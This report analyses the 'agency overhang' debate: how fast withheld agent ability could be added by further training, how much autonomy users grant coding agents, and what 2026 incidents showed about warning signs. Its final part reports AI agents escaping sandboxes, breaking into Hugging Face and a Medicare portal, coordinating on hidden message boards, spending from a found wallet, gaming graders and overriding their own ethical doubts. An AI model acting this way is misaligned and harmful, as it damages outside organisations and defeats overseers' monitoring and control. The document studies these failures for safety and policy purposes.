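These experiments show that an agent's score can greatly understate what its model can do. The size of the gap varies with the model and the task, and the difference between well-made coding scaffolds is often too small to distinguish from chance. The largest gaps don't show that a ban on agents would lead to equally large gains all at once, as people who worry about an overhang sometimes suggest, because every recent model in these experiments had already learned to act during post-training.

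If developers stopped training models for agency, their models would have much less practice in calling tools, recovering from errors or continuing from a summary of their own work. Such a model might do badly at first in Claude Code, as GPT-4 did in AutoGPT. The gap between it and a good agent could be far larger than anything in Starace's table, but closing it might also take far longer than changing a scaffold. We can't estimate the size of the gap or the time needed to close it from these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds they studied would look "comparatively amazing" next to a baseline without tool calls, and that baseline is much closer to the one a ban on agency would create.

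*Proof of Time* (2026) comes closest to supplying it. In its tests, models make judgments about scientific work, either in a single answer or as agents that can search a fixed collection of documents. On one group of questions, about academics, accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds when the models could use tools, but the effect on other questions was quite different. A model that answers directly hasn't looked through the documents, so some of the improvement must come from having the information, which a person could also provide by pasting it into a chat window. These models, too, could already use tools.

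### The experiment nobody has published

A better test would start with two copies of one model, saved at the end of its initial training. The developer would train one copy only to answer questions and the other in the usual way, with reinforcement learning on long tasks and plenty of tool use. Both copies would attempt the same new tasks, first as advisers to a person who carries out their suggestions and then as agents inside several good scaffolds. They would have the same documents and token budgets, and the researchers would repeat every run to see how much the scores vary by chance. The difference between the two copies' scores as agents would show how much ability a ban on agency had held back.

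In the next and more important part, a separate team would get the question-answering copy, a fixed amount of computing power and instructions to make it as good an agent as the other copy. The researchers would record the team's progress each week to measure catch-up time, which largely determines how steep the jump is.

Access to records of agents doing long tasks would make a big difference, so one team should work without them and another with them. The second team would represent a company that had kept building agents in-house. The initial training text also matters, because text from 2026 probably contains many transcripts of agents at work, and a model trained on it may have learned some agency before anyone tries to teach it.

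Repeating the experiment with an older and a newer model would test whether a longer delay produces a larger jump. If the newer model starts further behind its trained twin but catches up in the same time, the worry about overhang is largely right. If it needs proportionally longer, agents would improve at about the same speed after a long delay as after a short one. A large AI company could run the experiment with models it has already saved, though it might not want to publish the whole method, since the careless latecomer would want a fast way to turn a chatbot into a strong agent.

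## How fast, how cheaply and by whom agency can be added by further training

Nobody has published that experiment yet, so the best evidence on catch-up time comes from developers who trained a finished model to do something it had hardly done before. Most of them used reinforcement learning, and how it works helps explain why only some abilities can be learned in days.

### How scores turn into habits

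Suppose a developer wants its model to repair the cinema's ticketing fault unaided. It needs an environment, in this case a copy of the booking program that resets after every attempt, and an automatic score, in this case some hidden tests. The model tries the repair 16 times from the same starting point, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Say 4 of them pass the tests and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The training software then works out how each attempt compares with its group:

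A = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, and m and σ are the group's average and standard deviation. With m = 0.25 and σ = 0.43, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software changes the model's weights to make the words and commands in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely, and it limits the size of any single change.

An attempt that stops at the first error message scores 0, while one that uses the message to try something else sometimes scores 1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to try again, and to run the program before declaring the job finished, without anyone having to write these habits down. The same process will also strengthen a cheat, such as making the program print the one date that the tests check for, so the developer needs a scoring method that is hard to cheat.

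If all 16 attempts at a task fail, nothing distinguishes them and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works mostly on things a model already does occasionally. This helps anyone catching up after a delay, because a model that improved in the meantime will find the right repair by chance more often. But a model with no practice as an agent may never finish a month-long project by luck, so its training would have to begin with short tasks or examples to imitate.

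### Twelve days for DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually full account of such training by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started from an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in fields like mathematics and programming. It showed the model no worked solutions and scored only whether the final answer was right and the layout correct. After about 5.3 million attempts, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, up from 15.6% at the start of training.

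R1-Zero also learned to check its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, but its use rose sharply after step 8,000 of 10,400. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length at around that point, and accuracy jumped at the same time, so the longer limit may have mattered as much as the training.

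R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 more examples (most of them correct answers from an earlier stage) and then applied more reinforcement learning. It added helpfulness scores from another model only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that such scores are feasible only once the reasoning is solid. In one run where DeepSeek used them too much, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

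All this took 147,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. The two main training runs lasted less than twelve days in total on 512 chips. DeepSeek released V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The price leaves out the base model, the staff and the trials on a smaller model. The twelve days also leave out the time DeepSeek's researchers had already spent working out the training method.

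The gains were also very uneven, as a comparison of the two released models shows.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (engineering-style coding) | 49.6% | 53.3% |

R1 improved less on tests that were closer to an agent's work. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because scoring each attempt took too long. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. It is therefore good evidence that a model that lacked reasoning can gain it quickly, but much weaker evidence about agency. DeepSeek was optimistic, and wrote that an environment for tool use was "not hard" to build.

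Two years earlier, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 came closer to testing agency. It raised the share of METR's agent tasks that GPT-4 completed from 5% to 30%, about as large a gain as METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model. For the same reason, the progress of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, over GPT-4o would measure the effect of post-training only if all three shared a base model.

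### Tasks that take all day

DeepSeek's figures also allow a rough estimate of how longer tasks would affect the training schedule. Its software collected attempts in batches of 8,192 and updated the model 16 times from each batch, so 10,400 updates took 650 batches. R1-Zero's training lasted 198 hours, or about 18 minutes a batch. The batches have to run one after another because each uses the model as updated after the previous batch.

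If every attempt took an hour, 650 batches would need at least 27 days. If it took eight hours, they would need about seven months, and extra chips wouldn't help much. (This is an extrapolation from one training run, and a developer has ways around it. An agent may need far less than eight hours for a job that takes a person eight, DeepSeek suggests letting slow attempts finish in the background, and a better method might need fewer batches.)

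Catch-up time may grow with the length of a freeze, because better models could support agents that handle longer tasks, and each training attempt at a longer task takes more time. The effect would be small if practice on one-hour tasks carried over to day-long ones. If it didn't, the jump after a long freeze would be less steep than if catch-up time were fixed.

Somebody also has to build the environments. For software, much of the material already exists, because public code archives record millions of past changes. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn changes from 100 well-known projects into several thousand agent tasks, and four doctoral students checked the quality. A stronger model could probably do more of that work and need less checking, so a long freeze would make this part of catching up faster. There is no such archive for running a cinema, so a developer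 would have to simulate the customers and staff and decide what counts as a good month.

### Seventy-eight examples

Training a model to imitate agents takes even fewer resources. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on only 78 records of agents working on software and research tasks, each including the reasoning, tool calls and results. It scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, compared with 45.1% for GLM-4.5, the highest-scoring of four well-known models. They also report a 53.7% improvement over models trained on 10,000 examples. They conclude that agency comes from a few well-chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data, which they call the "Agency Efficiency Principle".

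One benchmark is limited evidence for such a broad principle. GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% without the 78 examples, so some models of that generation could already do a good part of the work. A small set of good examples may draw out habits a model learned in earlier training, and may fail on a model that never learned them.

The figures weaken one argument for slow catch-up, that records of long tasks are scarce. The 78 records average 42,400 tokens, or 3.3 million in total. One person would need about 14 weeks to think that much at the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought, and some of the text is tool output that nobody has to write. If a few dozen records were enough, a small team could produce them by hand within about a month of a freeze ending.

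Human demonstrations might well not be enough. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses the limits of imitation. For instance, a model might do better with an inhuman strategy than by copying people, or it might need more examples than anyone has. DeepSeek gives a similar reason for starting R1-Zero without worked solutions: people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts when they write down an answer. Imitation may be the quickest way to make a passable agent, but a very good one may still require reinforcement learning.

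### Alfour and his critics

In 2025, people on LessWrong disagreed about whether today's models have much unused ability left. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, started the dispute with *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025). His main example is GPT-3. When it came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Alfour thinks the same is true of every new model, because companies move on to the next one before they understand the current one.

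Many safety rules set a red line and require a company to act when a test shows that a model has reached it. He concludes that if the testers can't draw out the model's full ability, it may be far past the line by then. Trusting the test means believing that today's testers are better at drawing out ability than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years will be. He adds that people may notice the overhang only after a pause, when they keep finding new uses for models that haven't changed.

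One commenter argued the opposite, that the gap has probably stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning has drawn out much of the easily accessible ability. Models may lag on messy work without clear scores, but the commenter thought one could roughly bound that lag. If a model does very well on the tasks it trained on, one could assume that with more effort it would do about as well on messy ones, and then ask whether that would be dangerous. The commenter added that spending far more computing power on each answer might make abilities available 6 to 12 months sooner, but that few would pay for it.

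Another commenter took the arrival of reasoning models as evidence that an overhang in post-training had existed, but was unsure how much remained. Someone else thought that Claude Code rarely makes the mistakes seen in agents running a simulated vending business because Anthropic had put more training and better software into coding. A sceptic replied to Alfour that models mostly fail for lack of intelligence, and that no scaffold fixes shallow thinking. One commenter suggested asking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with enough work. Testing this could settle much of the dispute, if a company were willing to spend the money on old models.

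Alfour conceded that the gap had shrunk in some respects, and his critics conceded that some gap remained, so they differ mainly on its size. The critics have the better evidence for coding, where developers have trained models hardest and where METR's efforts added only 8 points to a model that OpenAI had already trained. Alfour's case is stronger in other areas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar view of hacking in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), writing that better elicitation keeps revealing a capability overhang.

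The critics say the gap is small because companies train their models on agent tasks at great expense. A freeze on agency would stop that training. So even if the critics are completely right about 2025, they have given no reason to expect a small gap in a world that stopped training agents in 2025 and kept improving the models. Their argument suggests that the gap would grow. The neglected kinds of work, like the vending business, may be the best preview of such a world, so it would be useful to know how quickly models improve at this work once a developer makes it a priority.

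Keeping the gap small has also taken time and money. One commenter claimed, without a source, that xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning on its model Grok 4 as for the initial training. If a first-rate agent needs that much, catching up would cost far more than DeepSeek's $294,000, and few organisations could afford it.

The industry's progress since GPT-4 gives a slower estimate. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another LessWrong post, says that models both notably larger than the GPT-4 of March 2023 and built with every current technique appeared only in late 2025. Over that period, agents improved from AutoGPT to Claude Code. If the post is right, a model of roughly GPT-4's size could support far better agents than anyone built in 2023, and the industry took up to two and a half years to learn how to build them. Some of that time went into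 improving the models in other ways, such as with better training text, so the figure overstates the time spent on agency alone.

### Who could do it

The original developer is best placed to add agency, since it has the weights, the chips and people who know the model. It may also have kept its old training environments. A rival first needs a base model of similar strength, but can then use any methods others have published.

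Open weights make further training possible for almost everyone else. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag held through a 24-month freeze on agency, anyone could download a model with 20 months of the improvement on the day the freeze ended. They could also download earlier models during the freeze, and would have no reason to wait. DeepSeek warned in its paper that users can weaken a public model's protections by training it further. Many companies and some criminal groups could afford a training recipe that costs $294,000.

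Open models might be less of a threat than Epoch's four-month estimate suggests, for two reasons. First, the estimate comes from a period when developers of open models could study the leading developers' products and, as ChinaTalk notes of the Chinese developers, train on their outputs. Without leading agents to study, they would have to discover more for themselves. Second, if first-rate agents need reinforcement learning on the scale claimed for Grok 4, most people who download a model could turn it into only a mediocre agent.

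That protection probably wouldn't last long once somebody succeeded. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. Two or three passes through the examples, with no reinforcement learning, transferred much of the reasoning ability. After a freeze, other developers could train their models in the same way on records of the first strong agent's reasoning and tool calls. They would then need much less time than the leader to add agency, unless the leader kept those records secret.

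Withholding a model's weights limits how much outsiders can retrain it. They can still write a scaffold around the model, but can retrain it only as far as the company's fine-tuning service allows. When METR fine-tuned GPT-4, OpenAI's service let it train the model to imitate examples, probably by adjusting only a small part of it, and offered no reinforcement learning. METR thinks that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results. A company that wanted to hold agency back could also refuse any training data that resembles a record of an agent at work. This would turn away some harmless customers, because a record of someone repairing a program looks much the same whether the model is being trained to explain the repair or to carry it out.

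### Three months to three years

No one has measured catch-up time, so any range is a judgement. After a two-year freeze, a well-funded developer would probably need three to twelve months to close most of the agency overhang in software and other work that a computer can score. For work that people have to judge, such as running the cinema, one to three years seems more likely.

The lower limit is three months because DeepSeek's twelve days were spent on problems that were quick to attempt and easy to score. An agent has to practise on longer tasks, in environments that a stronger model can't cheat, and the developer would want to repeat the training after finding mistakes. Three months is enough for this if most of the environments already exist. The upper limit for software is the seven months that eight-hour attempts would take, plus time to build new environments. The three years for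 other work is close to the time since GPT-4, with some allowance for the difficulty of scoring.

In the earlier calculation, a 24-month freeze followed by a 3-month catch-up makes agents improve 9 times as fast as normal. If the catch-up takes 12 months, the factor is 3, and if it takes 36 months, the factor is about 1.7. The worry about a sudden jump is therefore much stronger for programming and hacking than for most office work. Agents that can break into computers are also among the ones people most want warning about.

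These ranges assume that the freeze begins at a time like the present, when methods for training agents are public and records of agents are plentiful, and that the developer can move its chips to the task immediately. If the freeze had begun in 2022, before anyone had made these methods work for agents, the history since GPT-4 would be the better guide, even for software. A freeze would also take longer to undo if it lasted long enough for the specialists to leave and the old environments to become useless.

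## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

Even a very good agent leaves ability unused if people stop it at every step. This deployment overhang can exist only where people already have agents, so it gives some indication of how much ability goes unused when nobody is delaying agency. The main source is Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

### One turn in a thousand

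Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and sessions from Claude Code. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't tell which calls belong to the same task. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, though nearly all of them involve software. For privacy reasons, Claude rather than a person judged things such as how complex a task was and whether anyone was supervising it.

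The study measures autonomy in Claude Code mainly by the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

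Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic explains that beginners who approve each step beforehand have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

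The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so an "experienced" user with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Some of the rise may therefore reflect their leaving rather than users learning to trust the agent.

### Does this show unused autonomy?

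Anthropic infers a deployment overhang partly from how smoothly the longest turns grew. If turn length depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped whenever a new model came out. The steady rise suggests that users were gradually letting the models do more of what they already could. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

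The staff figures are weak evidence for an overhang, because Anthropic released stronger models in those months and a better agent needs less help. The smooth trend is more persuasive, but Anthropic also kept improving the software, and users may have given the agent bigger tasks. The study shows how much autonomy people granted. Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar users different amounts of autonomy and compare the results to find out how much the models could have handled.

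Anthropic thinks that METR's time horizon and the length of Claude's turns together point to an overhang, though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes of Claude's own running time. If an agent finishes in 20 minutes a repair that would take a programmer five hours, a 20-minute turn already uses the whole horizon. METR's tests also leave out interruptions by users and the damage a mistake could do.

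Anthropic itself caused some of the unused autonomy. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because they were asked to approve every command and file change.

### What outsiders found

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same pattern, in which most turns are very short and a few are long. It collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

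Anthropic's data and the independent data match less well on supervision. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In the independent data, Claude asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, a rate that stayed stable over the months of the study. Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. The developers in the independent data are early adopters working in public, which may explain some of the difference.

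Baumann and colleagues also found that only 59% of the code agents wrote survived into the versions developers saved. In sessions where agents wrote virtually all the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. The share of such sessions still grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The security comparison is observational, and people who leave everything to an agent may also choose different projects and check less. But it suggests that users can also grant agents more autonomy than the agents can use well.

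Data from a second provider show the same growth in what people delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long each Codex request would take an experienced person, which is closer to METR's unit than running time is. The share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates come from an automated classifier applied to a small sample of users, and they describe the tasks people requested, not whether Codex completed them.

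The comparison between OpenAI's staff and everyone else is more revealing.

| June 2026 | Individual users | Users in other organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of text produced by ChatGPT and Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

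Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would look similar wherever people had the same model, so differences in use must come from things like training, access to files and arrangements for checking the work. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits, and many of them work on the systems they are using, so few other workplaces could match them soon. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that a large volume of output isn't necessarily finished or valuable work.

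### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" in a broader, more commercial sense, defining it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI worries that too few people are using these capabilities, whereas people who fear an agency overhang worry that somebody will suddenly start using them.

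OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this gap by counting the tokens ChatGPT uses for reasoning. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as much reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much. Even among active users of the paid business version, 14% had never used a reasoning model. OpenAI calls the measure imperfect because it doesn't capture the most the tools could do. It compares users with each other, and the median subscriber may have fewer hard questions.

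OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the gap on how people use the tools. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he says workers give AI tasks that are far too small, such as a web search, or far too big. The technology analyst Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that if most people use ChatGPT no more than about twice a week and find no use for it on an ordinary day, talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need. His view deserves to be taken seriously because OpenAI's proposed remedy is wider use of its own products. Still, weak demand alone doesn't easily explain the difference between OpenAI's staff and its customers. Both explanations also imply that much of the unused ability has nothing to do with permission, because the people concerned have never tried to delegate anything.

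### Learning to supervise, or learning to click

The case for gradual deployment depends on people learning to supervise agents by using them. Anthropic found that interruptions rose, which is some evidence for this, but later data show that people also stop reading as they use agents more.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Yet 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said approving everything by hand defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These habits are self-reported, so the true share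 of careless approvals is probably higher.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate is not alarming in itself. The company therefore commissioned a test in which a single prompt during a coding session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

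The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so 13.6% may be too low for someone protecting their own booking records. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change that makes its product more convenient. But the decline within a session fits what the independent survey found. That decline is a serious problem for anyone who counts each approval as practice in supervision, because a cinema manager who has approved 750 requests may have learned mainly to click "approve".

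In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing step-by-step approval. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. Agents can therefore gain autonomy when a company changes a default setting, as well as through the slow growth of trust that the February study described. The new default may be safer than the old one if the automated check works as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, but it gives users a less gradual introduction to autonomous agents.

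### Unused autonomy with and without a ban

Releasing agents doesn't remove all unused capability. Some organisations had access to Codex but hardly used it, and most Claude Code turns ended within a minute. Early release therefore doesn't guarantee that use will keep pace with what models can do.

The same slowness would make the jump after a ban more gradual. The earlier calculation describes how fast agents' abilities would rise once developers could build them again, but the public's use of those abilities would rise more slowly, because the cinema manager would still need to find suitable tasks and decide how far to trust the agent. Adoption at OpenAI suggests that this delay can be short when an employer pushes staff to use agents. In its legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of AI output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April. Within another month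 it reached roughly 75%, helped by training sessions and cheap access. A lag among ordinary users also gives little protection against someone who wants to do harm, because that person can switch off the permission checks on the first day.

The second conclusion favours gradual deployment. People who have agents delegate larger tasks over time, and many develop a style of supervision that they could not learn under a ban. How much they would miss depends on what kind of knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions by Claude, while each prompt from an expert, meaning someone who knows the subject of the task, set off about 12. Novices achieved a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above.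 A manager who understands exactly how midnight showings should appear on a ticket would keep that knowledge through a ban on agents, but she would not learn from experience what agents tend to attempt and where they go wrong.

The data give people who prefer restricting agents to banning them a reason not to rely on approval of every step. People seem to pay more attention when they judge a whole plan, and Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to review and showing which ones can be undone. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant approval requests was usually an automated AI check, which users could not always control.

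## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about warning and response

People who favour releasing agents gradually expect them to fail early and visibly enough for others to respond. But agents could do serious harm without any milder failure first, or people could miss the milder failures, or see them and carry on anyway. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI has published enough dates to check what warning there was.

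### The weeks before Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got both and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. The agents also got into four other outside services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

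Milder failures had come first, during training. On 12 May, 60 days before the attack began, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal server. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. Security staff closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the messages. But the people leading that response didn't know agents had been using the server to communicate. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

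The agents failed early, and people at OpenAI saw some of the failures but did not get word to those deciding whether to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

OpenAI had a similar warning from a separate internal test, in which its long-running model escaped its sandbox and posted its method on GitHub. The company was already monitoring the chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor the July tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned about this kind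 of behaviour from the investigation.

The investigation also found warnings in the training records. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often and sent each other a growing number of unauthorised messages. Training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI learned of these trends only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

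Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Weaker agents would probably have given up, but these kept going. Many attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program required more than the answer they already had, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

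### Eighty-three days to reach Canberra

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia when the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some information. The agent got around the restriction and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government considered the impact relatively minor. The portal is separate from Medicare's main systems, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

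A real failure with little damage is just what gradual deployment hopes for, but this one stayed hidden for most of the summer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public. (Starting from the American date of 18 June gives a delay of 84 days, but on Australian time throughout it was 83.)

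OpenAI and the Australian government both contributed to the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which is understandable if, as it told the Australians, it was reviewing billions of runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the people whose system its agent had entered, and the size of the review doesn't explain that. The agency's security staff opened OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

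The government hadn't detected the intrusion on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The cinema chain would probably also miss an agent in its booking records, given that a national government missed one in its own files.

### How long the public waited

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted a month later, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

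OpenAI now keeps a public page of such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under this system in September. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one of the June cases, an agent under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment.

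The table compares some of these incidents. The delay runs from the start of each incident to the first public disclosure.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public heard | Delay in days | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 | some tests and training paused |
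| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 24 September | 97 | Australian taskforce and review |
| OpenAI agent spends from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September | mid-October | about 110 | report on OpenAI's page |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | 5 (10 for OpenAI's role) | training pause, announced 18 August |
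| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | about the same day | 25 September | 5 | 11-day pause |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to file false reports | 6 October | by 16 October | by 16 October | 10 at most | report on OpenAI's page |

OpenAI seems to have become much faster at finding failures since it extended its monitoring. But by mid-October the public could only know about October incidents that OpenAI had found quickly. An October incident that takes OpenAI three months to find will not appear on the page until January. A fair comparison with June has to wait until OpenAI has had as long to look for October's incidents as it had for June's.

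The public page also leaves out a lot. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. The counts may use different definitions, and one incident can affect several organisations. But if the figure of 80 is roughly right, the public had details of about a quarter of the incidents by mid-October.

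Some of the agents wrote down their own doubts, but an agent can state a warning in plain English without anyone acting on it. In another June case, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, then went ahead. The AI model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks the Hugging Face attack may also have originated in cheating that earlier training had rewarded.

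### Who noticed, and what release added

Every incident in the table happened during a developer's own testing, training or research. A laboratory that had never sold an agent could therefore have produced the same warnings and caused the same damage, so keeping agents in-house is safe only if the laboratory can contain them.

Outsiders nevertheless found several of the problems. Hugging Face caught the attack and, without knowing who was responsible, disclosed it five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, according to MacDonald (2026) in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and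 failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this detail, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

These outsiders could see the agents because the agents had escaped onto the open internet. Gradual deployment is supposed to provide a different kind of visibility, in which customers watch an agent do work they have given it. If OpenAI's sandboxes had contained the agents, other organisations would have been safer, but the public would have known less unless OpenAI had chosen to publish what happened inside.

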